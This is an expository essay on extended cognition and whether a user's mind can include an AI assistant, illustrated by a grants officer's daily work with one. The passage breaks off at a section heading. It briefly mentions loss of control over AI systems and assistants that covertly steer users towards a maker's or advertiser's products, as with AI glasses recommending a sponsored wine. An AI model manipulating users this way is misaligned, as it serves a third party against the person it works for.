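# Extended cognition and the distinction between human and machine intelligence

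## What does it mean for thinking to extend beyond the brain?

Extended cognition is the view that a person's thinking can take place partly outside the brain, in things the person uses, such as a notebook, a phone or a computer program. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the view its best-known statement in *The extended mind* (1998), when the obvious examples were paper diaries and pocket calculators. AI systems that hold conversations, draft documents and give advice are a harder test of the view. If a person's thinking can take place partly in such a system, the line between human and machine intelligence may no longer be clear, which could make the dangers of advanced AI smaller, larger or different.

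A grants officer at a charity might work with an AI assistant all day. She pastes in applications and reads its summaries, asks which ones break the fund's rules, corrects the letters it drafts, and before a meeting asks which of two projects looks stronger. She then defends a ranking that she could not have reached alone in the time, and that she could not easily divide into her own part and the assistant's. The ordinary description is that she did the thinking and the software supplied material for it, while the extended description is that some of her thinking took place in the software. This choice bears on who is responsible for the ranking, and on whether it makes sense to speak of her controlling the assistant as she would control a separate thing.

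### The argument from Tetris and from Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin by imagining a person who has to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. The person can rotate a shape mentally, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in the future, use a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Rotation by the implant seems to be as much a part of the person's thinking as ordinary mental rotation. Yet the button and the implant do the same computational work, and the only evident difference is that the button's work happens outside the skull. Treating them differently for that reason assumes that thinking must happen inside the skull, which is the point in dispute.

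In the computer game Tetris, players steer falling shapes into gaps and can press a button to rotate them. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also presented evidence that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, before they have decided where to put it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make recognition or search easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam, by contrast, is a pragmatic action, because the person wants the change itself.

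From these cases Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world helps a person carry out a task by doing something everyone would call cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. The outside part must also be coupled to the person, meaning that each affects the other and both shape what the person does. One sign of coupling is that the person performs worse when the outside part is taken away, as they would if they lost a piece of their brain.

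Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that minds depend on their surroundings, but in a weaker sense. They held that what a person means by "water" depends on which substance was around when she learned the word. That substance affects her meaning through a long history and makes no difference to how she moves now. In Tetris, the image on the screen affects the player in the present, and changing it changes what she does. Clark and Chalmers therefore call their position active externalism.

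The paper's most famous example responds to critics who accept that processing can extend beyond the brain but hold that beliefs and desires cannot. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, so that he can write down new information and look it up when he needs it. He also hears about the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that part of this belief was in the notebook.

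Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. They argue that this adds an extra step to every explanation of what Otto does, since he uses the notebook for nearly everything, and that nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly lists the museum as being on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men act on different beliefs, and the difference lies in what is written in their notebooks.

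The two philosophers consider other differences between Otto and Inga shallow. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but drink or surgery could also interfere with Inga's memory. Otto cannot read his notebook in the dark, but Inga keeps her beliefs even while she is asleep. Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga simply remembers. The philosophers compare this to the robot in the *Terminator* film, whose memories appear as a display across its field of vision, and suggest that they are still memories.

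These replies lean on particular facts about how Otto lives, and Clark and Chalmers set them out as four conditions:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

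They hold the last condition loosely, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and they allow that the notion of belief applies less clearly as more of the conditions fail. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail several of them, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. The grants officer fits that description much better than most people did then. But her assistant composes sentences she has never seen, let alone endorsed, so the fourth condition matters more for her than it did for Otto.

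Clark and Chalmers also accept that if Otto's beliefs are partly in his notebook, then so is part of Otto, and damaging the notebook might be morally comparable to injuring him. They suggest that one partner in a very close couple could likewise hold some of the other's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and ease of access. Opponents reject the argument before it reaches these consequences, mainly because a tool can cause or assist thinking without being part of it.

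### Functionalism, the theory of mind behind the argument

Inferring that two things are of the same kind because they do the same job requires a theory of what mental states are. That theory is functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the doctrine that the role a mental state plays determines what kind of state it is, whatever the state's internal constitution. This role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour.

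Pain is the usual example of how functionalism defines a mental state. On a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity may play this role. On this account, if a silicon state in an android played the same role, the android would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the idea that many materials can carry the same mental state, as many kinds of hardware can run the same program.

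Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to place. If the material does not matter, it is hard to see why the location should, so a notebook entry that guides Otto's actions as a memory guides Inga's qualifies as a belief. Much depends on how finely one describes the role. The notebook fills it if the role is simply to keep an address and bring it to bear when Otto wants to go out, but not if the role includes all the speeds and typical errors of human recall. Clark and Chalmers openly choose the broad description, and say that a wider notion of belief is more unified and more useful for explaining what people do. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018), some defenders of the view instead rest the case on the way people physically handle their tools, and others on the way tools supply what brains lack.

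Functionalism allows a human mind to include a machine part and a machine to have a mind of its own, but neither possibility implies the other. Otto's notebook can be part of his memory even though it remembers nothing by itself, and the android could feel pain in a world without humans. Someone can therefore hold that the grants officer thinks partly through her assistant while denying that the assistant has any beliefs.

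### Extended, embedded and distributed cognition

Supporters and critics of extended cognition agree that thinking relies heavily on tools. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defines the main rival view, embedded cognition, as the hypothesis that cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on props and structures outside the organism. On this view, the thinking itself still happens in the organism. A neighbouring approach, distributed cognition, studies how a group of people and tools together carry out a cognitive task.

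An airline cockpit shows how the three differ. As a jet slows down to land, the pilots must extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that reshape the wing so that it still gives enough lift. If the speed falls too far before they do so, the wing may stall. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes the procedure on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, drawing on an airline's operations manual and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time, the crew read the weight from a display, open a booklet of printed cards at the page for that weight, and prop it where both pilots can see it. They then slide small pointers, called speed bugs, round the rim of each airspeed dial. For a weight of 122,000 pounds, the bugs go to 227, 177, 152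 and 128 knots, the last being the landing speed. Later, when the pilots are busier, the bugs show them when to change the shape of the wing.

A defender of embedded cognition would say that any memory of the speeds is in the pilots' heads. The card and the bugs make the task easier, because the pilots can compare a needle with a pointer instead of recalling a number.

A defender of extended cognition could reply that the bugs do what a remembered number would do for the pilot flying the aircraft, and so are part of that pilot's own memory during the approach. This case is less clear-cut than Otto's, because procedure requires both pilots to check the bugs against the card and against each other's dials, which is nearly the opposite of accepting the information automatically.

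Hutchins takes the whole cockpit as his unit of analysis. He follows the landing speeds as they pass between two pilots, a booklet, a weight display, two dials and the pilots' conversation. The booklet serves as the cockpit's long-term memory. Each card has a weight and its matching speeds printed together, so a crew that picks the card for the right weight also gets the right speeds. He argues that such a system can have cognitive properties that do not reduce to those of the people in it. This can be true even if neither pilot's mind extends to the dashboard. According to Miłkowski and colleagues, extended cognition keeps an individual's mind at the centre, while a distributed system may have several centres or none.

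Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters. Rupert treats the embedded and extended hypotheses as competitors, and holds that if the extended one explains no more, scientists should keep the embedded one because it requires less change to existing theory. Miłkowski and colleagues regard all these approaches as guides to where an investigator should look, too abstract to yield predictions on their own and sometimes compatible. That attitude is sensible for somebody studying how crews land aircraft, since the observations are the same on any of these accounts, but it does not settle where a person ends. On the embedded account, the grants officer's mind does not include the assistant, however much she depends on it. On the extended account, her mind may now include some software. On the distributed account, the office is itself a cognitive system, and she and the assistant are distinct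 parts of it.

### Clark's claim that humans have always been hybrid thinkers

Clark (2000) later made a broader claim about human nature. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, he argues that the mixing of minds with tools is as old as speech, and that writing, numerals, printing and digital media each changed the working structure of the human mind. In one of his examples, someone multiplying 667 by 999 cannot do it in one mental step, but can multiply 9 by 7, write down the result, multiply 9 by 6, and so on. Pen and paper turn a problem that brains handle badly into a series of small ones that they handle well. In another, someone writing an article reads old notes, scribbles reactions in the margin, then rereads and rearranges them. Clark says that the brain's part is crucial, but that the larger loop of brain, body and page solves the problem.

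This differs in emphasis from the argument about Otto, whose notebook replaces something that healthy brains already do. The pen is useful in long multiplication because it keeps marks steady, which a brain does not do. Fingerhut (2021) notes in *Enacting Media* that accounts based on tools complementing the brain are now known as a second wave of the theory. These accounts suit an AI assistant better than the parity principle does, because the grants officer's brain cannot work through a pile of applications in seconds.

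Clark developed the essay into a book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, in 2003. He wrote in it that human reason has not stayed within the skin since at least the first meaningful words, and that now "the mind is just less and less in the head" (quoted in First Things' review, also titled *Natural-Born Cyborgs*). He returned to the theme in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). He writes in the abstract that it is our basic nature to build thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people view both the threats and the promises of the coming age.

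The history of thinking with tools is a good reason not to treat thinking with AI as unnatural, but it is weaker evidence that the results will be as good. Unlike paper and pencils, AI can adapt to the person using it, and a company can change it overnight. Clark anticipated the first difference in 2000, when he wrote that the line between tool and user becomes flimsy once tools continually adapt to their users as users do to them. He also called his account an impressionistic sketch that still had to become science.

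### Cognition, intelligence, agency and consciousness

People who say the boundary between humans and machines is vanishing often use four words interchangeably, but the boundary can blur in one of these senses while staying clear in the others.

Cognition is the processing that goes into remembering, recognising, reasoning and planning. Extended cognition is a claim about this processing, much of which is unconscious even inside the head. Consciousness is having experiences, such as the look of a colour or the feel of a headache. Clark and Chalmers do not claim that consciousness extends outside the head. They find this far from plausible in their examples, and allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone.

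Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across a range of tasks. Because it comes in degrees and tests can measure it, researchers can say that a person with a tool outperforms the same person without one, even if they disagree about where her mind ends. Agency is the capacity to pursue aims by acting and adjusting to the results. A pocket calculator may take part in its owner's cognition, but it has no agency.

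Agency is also where the comparison between humans and AI systems has changed fastest. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) contrasted brains, which learn by intervening in the world and seeing what happens, with text-predicting systems such as ChatGPT, which had only written descriptions of other people's interventions. He wrote that such AIs had no practical ability to act on the world and so could not test what they had learned. That was a fair account of most chatbots in January 2024, but it is now out of date because AI systems routinely run programs, inspect the results and try again. Clark had allowed for this possibility, and he also pointed to a difference that acting alone does not remove, which is that many of a brain's predictions concern the state of its own body, including thirst and hunger, and getting them right keeps the creature alive.

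### AI assistants, AI agents and the dangers ascribed to them

An AI assistant answers requests in conversation and leaves the next step to the person. Most assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate more. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps with little or no human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The same model can serve as either. The grants officer uses it as an assistant when she argues with it over a summary, and as an agent when she tells it in the evening to process the whole inbox and goes home. The kind of coupling Clark and Chalmers describe is much easier to find in the first case.

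The dangers people see in advanced AI include misuse and loss of control. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Alignment work is meant to prevent this by making an AI system's aims and conduct accord with what people intend or value. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, an AI system that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control is usually described as if people and AI systems were separate, but that description is harder to apply if some of the people do part of their thinking in the systems they are supposed to control.

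A slower danger is that firms, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions to AI systems, each for a good reason, until people have little say in what happens. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it. The grants officer could contribute to it if, some time in her second year with the assistant, she stops forming her own view of the applications before asking for the assistant's.

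## Can an AI system be part of its user's mind?

Suppose the grants officer's assistant also stores the fund's past decisions, her reasons for them, her promises to applicants and several hundred of her old letters. When she asks for a letter refusing an application, the software looks up the stored material that seems relevant and writes a draft in her style. Products like this already exist. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source add-on for an AI programming tool that saves users' decisions and preferences in text files and connects to their email.

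The case for extended cognition is different for looking things up than for writing drafts. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers's argument into a part about processing outside the brain and a more contentious part about beliefs outside it. Her example of outside processing is a calculator that a person keeps clipped on at all times and uses consistently. The assistant's drafting is like the calculator, and its stored notes are like Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers wrote their four conditions with the notebook in mind, so the conditions are a fairer test of the notes than of the drafting.

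### The four conditions applied to the assistant

Regular use is the easiest condition to meet, because the grants officer rarely sends a letter without consulting the assistant.

Access is in some ways easier for her than for Otto, who has to find the right page. She can ask what she told the youth theatre last spring. Many systems answer such questions by converting each stored passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. They then fetch the passages whose lists are closest to that of the question, which is more like being reminded of something than like turning pages.

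But the search can fail without anyone noticing. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark describe a chatbot they built to answer questions from Clark's published work. The chatbot could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the text was stored in single paragraphs. When they stored the same text in longer sections, the search missed the passage and the chatbot answered as if Clark had no cat. Inga's memory can also fail to retrieve a fact it holds, so this is no reason to treat the assistant differently from a brain. But the officer may break a promise because the search did not find it.

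Automatic acceptance is harder to meet. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should trust a language model in this way. It cites work from 2024 in which models asked to state their confidence mostly put it between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. The paper concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, so strictly speaking the model fails the original conditions and does not extend her mind.

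That conclusion applies only to people who use the model well, because the condition concerns what a person does, whether or not it is wise. An officer who sends whatever the assistant writes would meet the condition, but one who checks every figure would not, so only the careless officer's mind would include the assistant. A defender of extended cognition could avoid this odd result by requiring only that people trust the assistant by default. People also check their own memories when much depends on them, and nobody concludes that those memories are not theirs.

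The notes meet the condition of past endorsement better than the drafts do. The officer dictated some of the notes herself, and these are as much hers as the entries in Otto's notebook are his. The software inferred others from her letters, for instance that she refuses small charities more gently than large ones, and she may never have seen these notes. Clark and Chalmers are not firmly committed to the condition, so such notes might still count. The sentences in the drafts did not exist until she asked for them, so she could not have endorsed them beforehand. She can approve a sentence after reading it, but she could do the same with another person's suggestion.

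Otto's notebook also stays the same until somebody writes in it, whereas a company can replace the model behind the assistant overnight, and the same notes and request will then produce a different letter. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) notes that such tools can fail or change, and recommends that certification examine especially closely what happens when they do. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) adds that the company, not the user, decides how the system adapts to her. A system could fit her style closely and also have been trained on an advertiser's material without her knowledge.

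Clark and Chalmers might reply, as they did about the thief who takes Otto's notebook, that brains are vulnerable too. A stroke can change someone's memory overnight. But people regard a stroke as an injury, whereas companies routinely replace the models they run. If the assistant were part of the officer's mind, every update would be something like an operation on her, permitted by the terms of service. Either companies should treat updates far more seriously, or the assistant is not part of her mind in the way her memory is.

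By these tests, the notes she wrote or approved could reasonably count as part of her memory, but the drafts could hardly count as her beliefs. The drafting could still count as thinking done outside her head, as rotating the shapes in Tetris does, if close interaction is enough to make something part of a person's thinking.

### Does coupling show constitution?

The best-known objection to extended cognition is that coupling does not establish constitution, meaning that close interaction between a person and a tool is not enough to make the tool part of the person's thinking. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make this objection in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work. Someone crossing a slope of loose stones adjusts each step to the ground, and the ground shifts with each step, but the stones are not part of her legs.

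Adams and Aizawa also propose that genuine cognition involves representations whose meaning does not depend on convention, and that tools lack such representations. In their view, the words in Otto's notebook refer to 53rd Street only because English speakers use them that way, whereas the states of Inga's brain have their meaning without any such agreement. Clark has replied that reasoning with imagined diagrams is plainly thinking, even though the meaning of the diagrams is just as conventional.

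An AI system is an awkward case here because it produces new meaningful text. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare it with road signs. A stop sign has a purpose only because people gave it one. A program trained on traffic data could lay out new signs for a whole city, and those signs would serve a purpose even though the program had none of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think language models are like this program, so they accept that the meaning of a model's output is borrowed, but they still argue that the output can be part of a person's creative process.

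The same objection strengthens Rupert's embedded alternative, on which tools support thinking that happens in the organism. How often the officer uses the assistant, how easily she can access it and how far she trusts it all measure her dependence on it, which embedded cognition also predicts. Rupert also argued that outside records lack the detailed features of human memory. For example, people remember material better when they have produced it themselves, and a notebook shows no such effect.

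Another objection is that the theory would count too much as part of the mind. If regularly using and trusting something is enough, the officer's mind might include her search engine, the charity's filing clerk and the data centre where the assistant runs. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this, allowing that one partner in a close couple might hold some of the other's beliefs. But the theory becomes less informative about any particular mind as it includes more things.

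Clark has answered that the objection misdescribes the claim, because nobody thinks that coupling a notebook to a person makes the notebook think. A single nerve cell does not think either, but it is part of a process that does, so he argues that what matters is whether the larger process is cognitive. This reply shows that a part of a cognitive process need not think by itself, but it gives no way to tell the parts of a process from the things that merely affect it.

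Philosophers who study mechanisms count a component as part of a mechanism if changing the component changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes the component. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short research proposal, applies this test to people using AI. Oxygen fails the test as a part of the officer's reasoning, because thinning the air would affect her reasoning, but giving her a different problem would not change the air. The assistant passes, because editing its stored notes would change her decisions, and changing her goals would change its output.

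However, the officer's colleague at the next desk also passes this test, since the two influence each other's thinking all day. The proposal therefore also requires the person and the system to be highly integrated on eight dimensions that the philosopher Richard Heersmink set out in 2015, but it sets no numerical threshold.

Heersmink's dimensions include how reliable and lasting a tool is, how much the person trusts it, how information flows between the two, and how well the tool suits that person. They belong to the second wave of the theory, which treats tools as complements to the brain. This approach deals with Rupert's point about memory, because a notebook is useful precisely because it does not forget. Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that the parity principle fails when a tool does something no brain could do, since there is then no inner process to compare it with.

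But requiring resemblance to the brain also limited what the theory could count as part of the mind. A complementary account needs some other limit, and its main candidate is how closely a tool is integrated with its user. Philosophers had treated a tool as better integrated when its user stopped noticing it, as a skilled carpenter stops noticing a hammer. AI makes this dimension of integration misleading. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her strokes. She may not notice the racket at all, even though it anticipates and alters her actions in ways she is not fully aware of. In this case, no longer noticing the tool is a sign that she controls less of what she does.

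We cannot decide between the extended and embedded views by measuring how well the officer works with her assistant. The extended view would explain more if psychologists found that people and their assistants follow shared patterns of learning and error that could not be predicted by studying the person alone.

### AI extenders and the four ways of using a translator

Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, and Vold, a philosopher, leave most of this dispute aside and assume that tools can extend minds. They define a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual thing outside a person that is coupled to her to enable, aid, enhance or improve her cognition, and whose entire benefit is lost when it is absent. An AI extender is one that uses AI.

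They add that removing the assistant may take away more than the benefit it provided. If the officer has drafted letters with it for so long that she can no longer write a good one alone, losing it leaves her worse off than before she had it. The definition excludes drugs, which act inside the brain, and lessons, which stay with the person who learned them. It also excludes work that a person hands over completely, such as a novel sent away for translation.

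Hernández-Orallo and Vold use a notation in which A is a person and E is a system. A[E] is the person extended by the system and still acting as an individual, while A+E is a team of the two. A←E means that the system replaces the person or overrides her, and AE means that she has absorbed what it does and no longer needs it. A[∅] is the person after the system is removed, and they are most concerned about her safety in this case.

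Their main example is translation. They describe replacement, extension and internalisation, and mention collaboration only as a contrast, saying that an extender differs from a collaborator because it lacks autonomy. A translator and an AI system would then be a team only if the system worked autonomously.

| Notation | How the person translates a long contract | What happens if the system goes offline |
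|---|---|---|
| A←E | She uploads the contract and takes the finished translation. | She has no translation. |
| A[E] | She leaves routine clauses to the system, translates the hard ones herself and corrects its mistakes. | She can still translate, but less well than with the system. |
| A+E | An autonomous system takes half the contract, she takes the other half, and they check each other's work. | She has lost a partner and has twice as much to do. |
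| AE | She has studied the system's translations and now uses its methods without it. | Nothing changes. |

The same software could appear in every row. The rows differ in how she uses it, and a person can move from one to another in an afternoon. In the extension row, Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect someone who knows a little of both languages to translate much better with the system than she or the system could alone, because she learns where it fails and can correct translations that make no sense.

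On this account, the grants officer extends herself when she argues with the assistant over a draft, and lets it replace her when she tells it to answer the whole inbox overnight. If she writes better refusals after months of reading its drafts, she has internalised something. The notation is useful because it makes clear which of these cases someone means. But it does not answer Adams and Aizawa's objection. Losing an ability when a tool is removed shows only that the person depended on the tool, and someone who believes in embedded cognition could use the same definition and notation without accepting that E is part of A's mind.

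Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, criticise the account on two other grounds, arguing that autonomous systems can also extend a person's cognition and that an extension need not enhance it. They propose several dimensions of integration instead of a single definition, and distinguish systems that are constitutive of what a person does from those that complement it and those that substitute for it.

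Extending a mind does not seem to require improving it, and Clark and Chalmers's example supports this. Twin Otto goes to 51st Street because his notebook wrongly lists a museum there. If a notebook can hold a belief, it can hold a false one, and a false belief is no improvement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold tie extension to a positive effect, which makes it hard to describe an assistant that steadily worsens its user's judgement as an extension, although they warn about dependence and manipulation elsewhere in their paper.

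The point about autonomy is less certain. The 2019 paper tends to treat acting without instructions and being cut off from the user together, but a system can do the first without the second. Zhao describes scheduling programs that learn a person's habits and block out time in her calendar without being asked. Such a program acts by itself but takes part in her planning every day. Much of what a brain does also happens without anyone deciding on it. But the brain has no separate owner. And as an autonomous system pursues more of its own tasks for longer, it looks less like part of the officer and more like a colleague.

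### Midtended cognition

The size of each exchange may matter as much as autonomy. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo begin with a conference speaker who is criticizing a philosopher's writing and cannot find the word she needs. A colleague suggests "abstruse". The speaker accepts it, finishes the sentence and has said what she meant. They imagine AI systems constantly supplying such words, and call the result midtended cognition, combining "intended" and "extended".

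In their definition, midtended cognition occurs when a system's contributions become part of the process by which a person intentionally creates something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. She must take up the contributions while she is still working out what to say. A system that writes alongside her without affecting what she is doing does not qualify.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place interactions between a person and a system on a scale of depth. At the shallow end, the two exchange finished pieces of work, such as emails, pictures or songs. They call this conversation, and they include most present uses of chatbots in it. In midtended cognition, which is deeper, the system supplies words or notes within a piece that the person is still composing. The deepest interaction would be an exchange at the level of nerve cells, through a device connected to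 the brain. A second scale, which they call width, runs from a system that responds only to the last word typed to one that draws on everything its user has ever written and read.

By this measure, the officer is having a conversation when she asks for a complete letter, even though the assistant can draw on years of her correspondence. If she switches on a feature that finishes her sentences as she types, her writing may become midtended. Distinguishing the two cases seems better than calling both extended, because she can read and judge a whole letter, while a word offered mid-sentence can become part of her thought before she has considered it.

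Midtended cognition is defined as occurring when the system's words are constitutive of the user's creative process. The definition does not prove that they are, and Adams and Aizawa would ask how anyone could tell. A sense of authorship is weak evidence, since people can have it for poor reasons. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that a user may adopt a suggestion because it is what she was about to say, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that the system writes better than she does.

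In one of their examples, a diner hesitates over the wine list, and a voice in her AI glasses suggests a wine that suits the weather and the fish. She orders it and feels that she has chosen it. The producer paid for the suggestion, but she has drunk this wine before and might have picked it herself if she had seen it on the list. She therefore cannot easily tell whether it was the wine she wanted.

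### Digital Andy and the question of who is extended

All these accounts concern whether a system is part of a person. Smart, Clowes and Clark instead ask whether an AI system can have an extended mind of its own. Their chatbot, Digital Andy, combines an OpenAI language model with a store of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words in all. When someone asks a question, a separate program searches the store, adds the closest passages to the question and sends everything to the model, which writes an answer in Clark's manner. The model can therefore seem to use the store as Otto uses his notebook.

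The three researchers put 20 questions to the model, with and without the store. With no store and no special instructions, it treated "Who is Otto?" as a question about a Germanic name. With the store, it identified the man with the notebook. Surprisingly, it also identified him when they removed the store but told it to answer as Andy Clark, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as those it gave with the store. Clark's work was probably in the model's training data, so the store was partly redundant.

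Smart and colleagues do not think that redundancy alone rules out extension. If Inga could have remembered the museum's address but looked it up in a notebook, the notebook would still have guided her. Extension depends on whether the model uses the passages it receives, and some evidence suggests that it does. When asked about the "dark room problem", a puzzle about the theory that brains work by prediction, the model connected the problem with prediction only when it had the store.

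The paper treats a different problem as more serious. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model never decides to search anything. The separate program receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and displays the answer. One could just as well say that the model is an extension of the program. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although according to a footnote this is the lead author's view, and the three authors do not all agree on how much the problem matters.

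The paper also points out that newer systems can avoid the problem, because a model can start a search itself when it judges that it is likely to answer poorly. AI agents now do this routinely. If whatever starts and directs the exchange owns the extended mind, some AI systems now qualify at least as well as their users.

This matters for the grants officer because a person can also extend an AI system. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that their definition could apply in either direction. The officer is the natural centre of the process when she calls on the assistant for a letter. But if an agent working through the inbox stops to ask her whether a charity's accounts look sound, and then carries on, her role is closer to that of a notebook that the agent consults.

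### Zhao's criteria and the frequent conversation partner

Zhao proposes to settle such cases by measurement. Zhao's claim is that AI systems which people use for long enough can pass from modelling a person's thinking to being part of it. A system must meet three criteria together:

- Bidirectional adaptation means that the system learns how this user in particular decides things, while she changes how she thinks in ways that depend on this system. Removing it must harm her performance more than a switch to an equivalent tool would, and Zhao suggests that the two should have adapted to each other for at least six months.
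- Functional equivalence means that judges cannot tell the system's output from human work, that it copes with new cases about as consistently as the person does, and that its internal organisation matches hers, for instance by treating as similar the things that she finds similar.
- Causal coupling means that altering the system's state changes what this user does next, and changes it more than it would for other people.

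Zhao sets a numerical threshold for functional equivalence. If people can predict their own schedules for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy, and individuals vary by about 8 per cent, then a system must reach 69 per cent accuracy, which is 92 per cent of the human score.

Zhao measures bidirectional adaptation with mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition is I(H_t; A_t) > τ, where H_t and A_t are the states of the human and the AI system at time t, and τ is a threshold. Mutual information is zero when the two states are unrelated and rises as each becomes a better predictor of the other.

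In a simple version, the officer approves half of all applications, and the assistant forecasts her verdicts with 90 per cent accuracy for approvals and refusals alike. The mutual information between forecasts and verdicts is then about 0.53 bits per application, out of a possible 1. It would be the same for a colleague who has worked beside her for ten years and forecasts her verdicts equally well. Mutual information measures how closely two things match, but not whether one is part of the other.

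Zhao proposes setting the threshold τ from the mutual information between human collaborators on the same task, so that a person and an AI system must be at least as closely matched as two people who work together. But two people who work together are usually two minds. If τ is the average for such pairs, some human pairs will exceed it and pass the same test. If τ is higher than any human pair has reached, exceeding it would show an unusually close partnership, but a further argument would be needed to show that the partnership is a single mind.

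Mutual information is also symmetrical. We learn as much about the assistant from the officer as about the officer from the assistant, so the measure cannot show which of them is extended. It can even be high between two people who have never met, if they take their opinions from the same newspaper. Requiring causal coupling rules out this case, since changing one person's opinions would not affect the other's.

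Even together, the criteria do not exclude the colleague. After ten years he may write letters that nobody can tell from the officer's, handle new cases as she would and weigh applications in the same way. She has adapted to him as much as he has to her, and when he changes his mind she often changes hers. A thermostat also interacts with a house in both directions, but Zhao excludes it because it cannot cope with new situations or match its owner's preferences across different contexts. That reason does not exclude the colleague, who can do both.

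Otto's notebook does not qualify, because Zhao ranks systems on five levels of integration and puts notebooks on the lowest, as mere storage, which counts as tool use. A test that the colleague passes and the notebook fails is measuring something very different from the original idea. The test also fits poorly with complementary accounts, because functional equivalence requires the system to do what the person does, and pen and paper are valuable for doing what she cannot.

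Zhao answers Adams and Aizawa by putting the burden of proof on them. Critics say that a perfect model of the weather is not weather, so a perfect model of a person's thinking need not be part of her thinking. Zhao replies that a weather model stands outside the atmosphere, while the assistant is in a continuous loop with its user. Anyone who still sees a difference, Zhao argues, should name an observable property that the assistant lacks. A functionalist may find this persuasive, and Zhao acknowledges that the framework requires functionalism. Adams and Aizawa will see this as the original mistake, because being in a loop with someone is what they mean by coupling.

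Nobody has yet shown that a real assistant meets all three criteria. Zhao cites one study in which programmers reorganised their work around a code-completion tool and another in which writers' opinions moved towards those expressed in a language model's output. Neither study measured everything needed to establish even one of the criteria, bidirectional adaptation, and Zhao accepts that both results might reflect lost skill or people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

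The colleague is not part of the officer's mind because he has purposes of his own. He can disagree with her about what the fund is for, keep working when she is away, or resign. Her stored notes can do none of this, and they matter only when she, or software working for her, uses them. Smart and colleagues' point about who starts the search is a better guide than any measure of closeness, although it should also cover whose aims the exchange serves. By that standard, there is a fair case for counting an assistant as part of how she thinks if it waits for her questions and answers them from her own notes. The case is weaker if it starts tasks unasked or steers her towards its maker's products, however well it predicts her.

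## Does close integration erase the difference between human and machine intelligence?

Even if the grants officer really does some of her thinking in her assistant, her intelligence and the assistant's could still be of different kinds. People who say that the boundary has gone may mean that it is unclear where a piece of thinking happened, who had an idea, who sets the goals, who deserves the credit, whether people and machines work differently inside, or which of them has experiences. For a single piece of joint work, some of these questions can have obvious answers while others have none.

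### A proof by people and an AI system

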